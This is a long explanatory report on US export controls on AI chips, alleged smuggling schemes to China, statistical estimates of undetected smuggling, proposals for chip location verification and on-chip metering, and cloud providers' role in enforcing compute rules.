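Export controls on AI chips can slow a country's AI development only if most of the chips stay out of that country. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have been moving them there anyway. Prosecutors have described several schemes in detail, but the only figures for undetected smuggling are statistical estimates with very wide ranges.

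### The controls since 2022

The US government rates a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is how many trillion operations the chip performs each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840.

The October 2022 rule required a licence for chips that passed a performance threshold and could also exchange data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that this was legal, but officials believed such chips could train models nearly as well as the restricted ones. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, dropped the connection-speed test. According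 to Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023), a chip now needed a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS added the density test to stop buyers from matching a restricted chip with a larger number of small ones.

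Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400 and a low density. Its memory is faster than the H100's, so it is better at inference than its TPP suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s when the Trump administration halted sales in April 2025. The administration let Nvidia resume sales three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). China then restricted H20 imports.

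The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone much further by creating a worldwide licensing system with different tiers of countries and controlling the weights of some models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally remove most of it until November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

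The legal news service JD Supra reported that in December 2025 President Trump announced Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect the following month. The Bureau, which had presumed it would refuse such licences, now reviews applications case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies because it has the same TPP as the H100 and its bandwidth is under the limit, but Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, does not, since its B200 has a TPP of about 36,000.

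Since 19 November 2026, sellers have also needed licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the user is headquartered in the United States. BIS cited the risk of diversion. The same rule restricts the use of chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies.

### The known schemes

The policy analyst Gregory Allen told a House committee in written testimony that there is no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023. By mid-2024, journalists had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. Indictments and news reports have revealed more than ten schemes, according to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview with a CSET researcher. They range from a student with six chips to companies that allegedly diverted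 tens of thousands. In the larger schemes, a buyer outside China typically claims to be the final user and then sends the chips on.

Operation Gatekeeper is the large case with the firmest evidence, because it led to guilty pleas. In October 2025, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s under false shipping papers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's December 2025 announcement of the operation, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Investigators seized more than $50 million in chips and cash, and prosecutors charged two other men.

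The $160 million figure overstates the value of the chips smuggled, because it includes attempted smuggling. That sum would buy 6,400 chips at $25,000 each, the price in two similar cases, but Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from this case as having reached China, based on the plea deal.

The biggest case concerns servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people: its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, and that "most" of the servers went on to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge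 U.S. Artificial Intelligence* gives the value of servers diverted to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when it was at least $510 million.

Prosecutors say that after the real servers had left for China, the defendants used thousands of non-working replicas to deceive Supermicro's own auditors. They also say the defendants tried to deceive government inspectors in the same way. If so, visiting the warehouse did not establish where the chips were.

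Some smaller cases follow the same pattern. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an alleged attempt to obtain chips worth millions of dollars and send them to China through Thailand. The department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* reports that prosecutors in Florida charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia chips. Most of what prosecutors have said about the schemes remains unproven.

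Smugglers can also make far more money than the government spends to stop them. Just three reported cases together probably earned $140 million in profit, while BIS's annual enforcement budget was $55 million, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CNAS recommended more money for BIS, rewards for whistleblowers, and checks on the location of exported chips. The proposed Chip Security Act would require those location checks.

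### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang's testimony

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade. Bloomberg reported that these imports contained at least 136,000 chips, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining chips, roughly 50,000, may have gone to China, but they may also have been in storage or in transit, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them were smuggled.

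Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as quoted in Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). This was his first acknowledgement of the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reported that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain.

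Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and had not knowingly diverted anything. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he said Nvidia was investigating Megaspeed and had found no proof of smuggling, although Megaspeed had blocked some of its attempts to inspect shipments. Senators were sceptical, partly because Huang had had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He said he did not believe she was a spy. In her opening statement, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying repeatedly to justify sales to China (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

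Both of Huang's main statements could be true, because a manufacturer can follow the rules for every sale and still lose track of chips that pass through a server maker and a cloud company. In that case, Nvidia would not have broken the law, but compliance by the seller would not be enough to keep chips out of China.

Five days after the hearing, prosecutors extended the Supermicro case to Megaspeed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen, for conspiring with Liaw and others to divert servers on behalf of Megaspeed, its customers and others. Prosecutors say some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. Liaw is awaiting trial, and Shao is a fugitive, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*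 (2026).

### Estimating the undetected part

CNAS made the first prominent estimate of chip smuggling to China, for 2024. It simulated two routes, one in which shell companies buy small quantities from resellers and one in which cloud companies set up as fronts buy large quantities directly. CNAS took plausible ranges for the number of front companies and the size of their orders from news reports, then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges to produce a spread of possible totals. The median was about 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS also found 132 online listings in China for controlled chips. The sellers' stated stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable.

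Epoch AI approached the quantity from both ends of the trade. At the supply end, it listed every publicly alleged diversion in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, then scaled it up for schemes that nobody had detected:

smuggled total = detected chips that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

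Nobody has measured what share of smuggled chips is detected. Epoch AI chose a median of about 25% and a range of 10 to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its median total of 530,000 H100-equivalents therefore implies that about 130,000 of the 282,000 reached China. The table keeps that 130,000 fixed and varies the share detected. The last column assumes that China has another 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, as Epoch AI's figures imply.

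| Share of smuggling detected | Smuggled through 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share of China's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million | 52% |
| 25% | 520,000 | 30% |
| 50% | 260,000 | 18% |
| 80% | 160,000 | 12% |

So depending on a number that nobody knows, smuggling is either a minor source of China's computing power or the largest one.

Epoch AI also estimated smuggling from sales within China, multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, it reached a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years. Combining the two methods gave 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

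| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, measures China's computing power in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025 without naming its source, but Epoch AI's count of 466,000 is consistent with it. Epoch AI's total is higher in H100-equivalents than in chips because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which are much faster than the H100.

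The three estimates share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers largely from CNAS, and all three rely on the same few newspaper investigations. Epoch AI also averaged its two methods, which produced a narrower range than either method alone. That is reasonable if the methods' errors are unrelated, but shared sources could bias both in the same direction.

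The two largest entries in Epoch AI's list, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of the alleged total. Epoch AI treated them as separate in April 2026 because Megaspeed's known suppliers did not include Supermicro. Prosecutors have now linked the two, so the list may count some chips twice.

Trade records offer a more independent check. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of Epoch AI's findings, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port, but a sixfold difference in servers is hard to dismiss. The gap also makes the lowest smuggling estimates less likely, since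 Malaysia is only one route.

### Whether the controls still bind

Even with smuggling, China has much less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips would bring China's total to just under 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million. This comparison leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but it suggests that sales controls still limit how much computing China can do at home.

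Buyers' behaviour also points to a shortage. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which few companies would pay if legal chips were plentiful and as good. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had used Chinese chips for training. But CNAS also cites a September 2024 *Financial Times* report that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which suggests that any shortage was not severe at the time.

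In the three months after the United States banned H20 exports to China in April 2025, smugglers moved over $1 billion worth of AI chips into the country, the *Financial Times* reported. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Legal H20 imports had totalled around 220,000 H100-equivalents over a little more than a year, or about 50,000 a quarter. Smuggling may therefore have supplied nearly as much raw computing power as the ban removed, although some of those chips would have been smuggled without the ban, and the comparison does not account for the H20's fast memory. Grey-market demand appeared to fall when the United States lifted the ban.

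Chinese companies also want to buy H200s legally, and the United States approved sales to ten of them, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In July 2026 a US official told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August, China let ByteDance and Tencent import a limited number, but most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation, about as much as the Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case bought in two years.

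According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She did not explain why. Around 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Their combined arithmetic speed is close to Epoch AI's median estimate for all AI chips smuggled into China through 2025.

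In late 2026, the tighter limit on the H200 came from the Chinese government, which wants companies to depend less on American technology. This makes the American controls harder to judge. Beijing may have concluded that domestic chips are good enough, or it may accept a shortage now to build up its own industry. AsiaOne reports that Chinese companies' demand for computing power is growing, which fits the second explanation better. The American rules still matter for Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China and which smugglers' customers wanted most in 2025.

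### What a small leak can train

The 1,776 chips that Epoch AI attributes to Operation Gatekeeper are less than half a percent of its estimated total of smuggled chips. If they were all H100s running at 40% of full speed for 90 days, they could perform about 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly half the European threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then three years from now the same 90-day run could train a model that would take 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP today. If it falls tenfold a year, that figure is 5.5 × 10^27.

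Enforcement therefore has to become more thorough every year to deny buyers the same ability. Suppose smugglers try to supply 660,000 H100-equivalents to a buyer with no other source of chips, and a government wants to keep the buyer from getting enough to repeat a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days.

| | H100s needed for the run | Share of chips to intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 32,000 | 95% |
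| In three years, if the requirement falls 3× a year | 1,200 | 99.8% |
| In three years, if it falls 10× a year | 32 | 99.995% |

Enforcement agencies are unlikely to reach the last two rates. The CSET researcher in Tavenner's interview thinks smuggling can't be prevented completely, and says the aim is to find and disrupt the large networks. China could also carry out many runs of this size without smuggled chips, because it has 1.2 million H100-equivalents from other sources.

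The result is different for the most advanced models, because the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. A stock of smuggled chips just large enough for today's largest run would provide less than 1% of the compute needed for the largest run in three years. To keep up, smugglers would have to supply five times as much each year as the year before. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled compute tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, and part of that increase was a response to the H20 ban. Two years are too few to establish a trend, but on these figures smuggling grew more slowly than the compute used in the largest runs.

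Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed within months of the leading American models on many tests. Smuggled chips probably helped, but legal chips, computing power rented abroad, better algorithms and distillation may also have helped, and nobody has separated their effects. Developers can also be only months behind in test scores while having a large shortage of compute. A developer with far fewer chips can match the best model from a few months earlier and still be unable to serve its own model to as many users or run as many experiments.

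## Assessments of chip tracking and on-chip checks

Sellers and officials often lose track of AI chips soon after a sale. Prosecutors say the defendants in the Supermicro case tried to fool inspectors with non-working replicas. The technical remedy closest to use is location verification, which covers any method that lets a chip's owner prove where the chip is. Some researchers go further by proposing chips that count their own operations or stop working without a licence.

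### Timing a chip's reply

The leading method uses the travel time of a signal. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and returns it, and the landmark times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

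A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore places the chip within about 1,000 km. Radio signals travel 50% faster, so a cautious regulator might allow 1,500 km. If the landmark is in Singapore, either distance rules out mainland China and even the southern island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away.

A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore could be in China, or in Malaysia on a poor connection. An owner can also delay a reply on purpose, though they cannot make it arrive faster than the signal travels. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that a deliberately slowed chip would have a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe. The method is weakest near borders. Hanoi is less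 than 200 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in under two milliseconds to rule out China.

The test locates the key rather than the chip, so if someone extracted the key, another device could answer from the approved location. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's documents, the key is on the chip itself, where it is very hard to remove. A determined smuggler with specialised tools might still extract it.

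GPS is more precise, but its signals often fail to penetrate data centres and are easier to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a larger IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At that price, $1 million would pay for only ten servers for four years, so the lower estimate probably depends on covering fewer places or renting existing servers. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s that used Google's cloud. Even $12.5 million a year is less than 3% of the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for BIS for 2027.

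### The Georgetown comparison

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, examines which methods would work well enough to help enforce export controls, and at what cost. It reviews five types of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management software and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and signal timing, which CSET calls ping-based location verification.

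They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. None of the other methods was secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough. Video inspections are hard to secure. Avellar (2026) warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that an owner could stage one or generate the footage with AI.

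CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. Nobody knows how much smuggling goes on, so it helps that this result held across so many assumptions. But timing could find more chips per dollar and still miss most smuggled chips. Feldgoise says that timing has serious limitations and that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling it would deter. CSET recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets the four criteria, with physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads.

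A chip cannot respond while it is switched off. Avellar notes that signal timing therefore reveals little during shipping and storage, when many chips change hands. A chip that does not respond may be in a warehouse, under repair or in China. If BIS tracked a million exported chips and 1% did not respond for innocent reasons, it would have 10,000 false leads. BIS would need a deadline for new chips to report, a record of who bought each one, and staff to investigate. Avellar suggests using timing as a first check and sending inspectors only when something looks wrong.

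Timing checks would have helped detect the alleged replicas, because a non-working copy cannot sign a reply. They would not reveal who uses a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that real-time tracking is infeasible at scale, partly because it would require reliable international cooperation.

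### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. The Act would require exporters to secure controlled AI chips with a mechanism for detecting diversion. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

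The sponsors said that the necessary technology already existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, disagreed. In July 2025 it joined other industry groups in calling the requirements "burdensome" and asking for a review of their feasibility before Congress legislated. In March 2026 it called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

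Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives were more positive in private. He told MIT Technology Review that their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the bill, so his account alone would be weak evidence.

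Nvidia's own product supports his view. In 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The results would be available for BIS audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses signal delays and data from the servers.

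Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 data-centre chips, probably around 1% of the world's AI compute. The new requirement would apply to cloud companies like Megaspeed, but it may not cover a front company that says it wants servers for its own use. Nvidia has shown that tracking can work with customers who install the software, but not yet with those who want to avoid being tracked.

Much of the argument over feasibility assumes a stricter law than the one Congress has been considering. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Under the bill, signal timing is only one of about four options, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. Newsroom America reports that inspections or statements by the companies themselves could also suffice. Commerce would have a year to impose the requirement,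 which would apply "to the maximum extent practicable" using techniques feasible when the law takes effect.

These options make the law easier to obey but could weaken it. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that the Act requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring, and CSET found that inventory software was not secure enough. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that the committee's text allows "periodic" inspections but doesn't require surprise ones, so an owner could prepare for the visit.

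The Act had not become law by 8 December 2026. That day a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House could vote within days, and the chip measures seem to have a good chance of passing. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include them and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

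### Backdoors and trust abroad

Critics have compared location verification with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US proposal to give the government access to encrypted communications. Chinese officials questioned the security of Nvidia's chips after the Act was introduced. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors or "kill switches" and argued that both are a bad idea.

Signal timing shows the landmark that a reply made with a particular key arrived within a certain time. It doesn't let the landmark read the customer's data or stop the chip. It still adds some security risk, because the chip or its server must answer messages from outside, and an attacker might exploit a flaw in the software that handles them. Some operators keep sensitive machines off the internet. They would need an exception, or a landmark the regulator trusts inside the building.

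The commercial objection is that foreign customers may not believe these assurances. If they see American chips as surveillance devices, they may buy from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, and the United States would lose the sales and the information. Beijing has encouraged such worries. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's criticism of the plan to put three chip measures, including this Act, into the defence bill.

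Supporters expect the opposite effect on sales. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, argues that BIS must now choose between broad restrictions, which drive buyers to Chinese suppliers, and looser ones, which let smugglers obtain more chips. The group says BIS could approve more exports if it could check where chips were. This is plausible for countries such as Malaysia, where buyers now need a licence because of the risk of diversion and may prefer a tracked chip to a long wait or a refusal.

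Neither side has measured the effect on sales. Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds will give the first real evidence, since customers who object strongly enough can look for another supplier. Huawei's chips were well behind Nvidia's when Transformer compared them, so many customers who object may still buy from Nvidia, though that could change as Chinese chips improve.

### Meters, proofs and locks

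Location checks can help enforce a ban on exporting chips to a country, but an agreement to limit training would also need evidence of what chips are doing, wherever they are. Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy of 20 hardware mechanisms groups them by purpose (monitoring, verification or enforcement) and by readiness, on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative".

A meter on the chip would count operations. At 40% of full speed, an H100 performs 10^21 operations in about 29 days, so a regulator could issue monthly allowances of that size and require the owner to account for each one. Ansari describes three designs:

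| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Existing counters | Use the H100's built-in counts of operations, memory use and power | Engineers made them for debugging, and the chip's control software can access them |
| Many small security blocks | Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and blocks essential circuits without a valid licence | The blocks are spread across the chip, with no single protective barrier |
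| Guarantee processor | A second processor in a tamper-proof case watches everything that enters or leaves the AI chip | It is a single point of failure, and nobody knows how much it would slow the chip |

The security blocks would take up little space on the chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Security is a harder problem than space. Ansari suggests using existing counters for domestic rules when companies cooperate, and guarantee processors when a regulator needs more assurance, but cites an assessment that no working prototype of an on-chip mechanism exists.

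A count of operations does not show whether a chip was training a model or answering questions, or which other chips worked on the same run. Researchers therefore also want a proof of training. In one approach, the developer saves the model's weights at intervals and keeps a record of the training data. An inspector then repeats randomly chosen stretches of the run and checks that each one produces the next saved version. If a developer divided a run into 1,000 equal stretches and falsified 20, an inspector who repeated 100, using a tenth of the original compute, would have about an 88% chance of catching at least one falsified stretch. Small rounding differences between chips could complicate the comparison.

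Such a proof covers only the runs that a developer declares, so it works best with a meter. Suppose the meters in a data centre recorded 5 × 10^25 operations and the declared work accounted for 3 × 10^25. The operator would then have to explain the other 2 × 10^25 to the inspector.

A lock would go further and stop a chip that had used up its allowance or lacked a valid licence. The objection to kill switches is strong here, because whoever controls the licences could shut down another country's data centres in a dispute, and so could anyone who stole the signing key. Governments could reasonably refuse a lock even if they might accept a location check.

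Ansari finds that metering, proof of training and built-in enforcement are the mechanisms a treaty needs most and also the least mature. Under a treaty, they would have to withstand a state with its own chip engineers, whereas a company may cooperate with an auditor to keep its licence. Ansari argues that the hardware should reveal tampering, even if it cannot prevent it. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies a similar standard when it verifies that states do not divert nuclear material. Revealing tampering is a more realistic goal than preventing it, but inspectors must examine the chips and governments must respond to broken seals.

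### Chips already in use

These checks all work best on chips that haven't been sold yet. Recent Nvidia chips already hold the key used for signal timing, so a software update could add location checks to many of them. But the owner must install the update and connect the chip to a landmark, and someone who bought smuggled chips has no reason to do either. Nvidia could make future software updates depend on location checks, which would inconvenience these buyers but not disable their chips.

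No update can add a security block or guarantee processor to a finished chip. Ansari allows five and a half to eight years for meters to arrive and spread. Older chips would become a smaller share of the world's compute in that time, but their number matters more than their share for reaching a fixed level of AI ability.

If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a 90-day training run that takes 32,000 H100s today would take 5 to 76 by the time meters were widespread. Even if it falls only 1.5-fold a year, near the bottom of the published estimates, the run would take 1,250 to 3,400. Many of the millions of chips already in use will wear out, but a tiny fraction of those left would be enough for such a run. Meters could do more to limit the largest future runs, which will need huge numbers of new chips, as long as every major chipmaker, including those in China, builds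 meters into its chips.

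## The record of cloud providers as gatekeepers

Cloud providers keep the chips they rent out, so they are well placed to enforce rules about who uses them. But until November 2026 governments asked little of the providers, and Chinese companies legally rented chips that they could not buy.

### Four roles for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for companies that supply computing power. As securers, they protect models and customers' data from theft. As record keepers, they record how much compute each customer uses. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and some claims about their work, such as whether a training run passed a legal threshold. As enforcers, they refuse or cut off customers who break the rules.

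Governments already use private companies as gatekeepers. Airlines check passengers' identities, banks look for money laundering, and cloud providers must report images of child abuse. The four roles differ in how much power they give the provider. A provider that only keeps records can help investigators trace a developer after an accident, while one that enforces rules can shut down another company's business.

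### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Providers collect much of the relevant information to send out bills. They know who pays, how many chips the customer rents, of what type and for how long. This sets a ceiling on the customer's compute:

maximum compute = number of chips × seconds × operations a second per chip

A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and probably about 10^24 at 40% of full speed. The provider can therefore tell from the bill alone that the customer did not complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP on those chips.

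Power use and network traffic help to show what kind of work the chips are doing:

| | Large training run | Serving a model to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Thousands working as one group | Many small groups, each running a copy |
| Timing | Steady for weeks or months | Rises and falls with users' demand |
| Traffic between chips | Very heavy across the whole cluster | Mostly within each small group |
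| Traffic with the outside | Little once the data have arrived | A constant stream of questions and answers |

Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use such data to recognise large training runs. Training by trial and error looks more like inference than other training does.

False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs, and its software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. The software would flag 19 of the training runs and 49 other jobs. The provider would have to question customers about 68 jobs instead of 1,000, but it could not fairly cut anyone off on this evidence.

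A provider also cannot tell what data a model was trained on, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues suggest confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program in a sealed part of its memory and signs a statement of what it ran. With more research, customers might be able to use this to prove these facts without revealing anything else.

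### Identity checks that never took effect

A know-your-customer rule requires a provider to identify a customer before serving it. Executive Order 14110 called for such a rule for foreign customers of American cloud providers, and for reports when one of those customers trained a highly capable model. The Commerce Department proposed the rule in January 2024 and would have required foreign resellers of American services to carry out checks too. It had not finished the rule when President Trump repealed the order a year later. Heim and colleagues had wanted to extend the checks to American customers, since an American company could also develop a dangerous model.

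The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration never enforced, would have given cloud providers a commercial reason to cooperate. It put countries such as Switzerland and Saudi Arabia in a middle tier and would have capped each country's chip imports between 2025 and 2027 at a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million. That is about 50,000 H100s, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). Cloud providers that the US government had vetted could have built data centres there without their chips counting towards the cap.

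In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a very large model, but the governor vetoed it. The EU AI Act imposes duties on those who develop, sell and use AI, and has no equivalent check on people who rent chips. China has long required real-name registration for many online services, but registration identifies users without measuring what they compute.

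### Renting what cannot be bought

Chinese companies began renting American chips through the cloud early. TechRadar's *Banned Chinese firms are simply renting US cloud tech* describes a *Financial Times* report that blacklisted companies were getting access through intermediaries. Some rentals were small. According to 3DTested's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*, Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 on an Amazon cloud account with A100s and H100s, obtained through Yunda Technology. At $3 per chip-hour, that would pay for 13 H100s for a month.

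Later rentals were far larger. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 B200s. Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. Tan wrote in May 2026 that all this was legal, and would have been even if the data centres had been in the United States.

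Tan says that INF Tech had enough chips to fine-tune a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train one. That is roughly true of the largest training runs. But if INF Tech's chips were as fast as B200s, they were equivalent to about 5,200 H100s. At 40% of full speed, that many could perform 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, which is above the European threshold. Tencent's 15,000 B200s were equivalent to about 34,000 H100s and could perform 10^26 FLOP in the same time.

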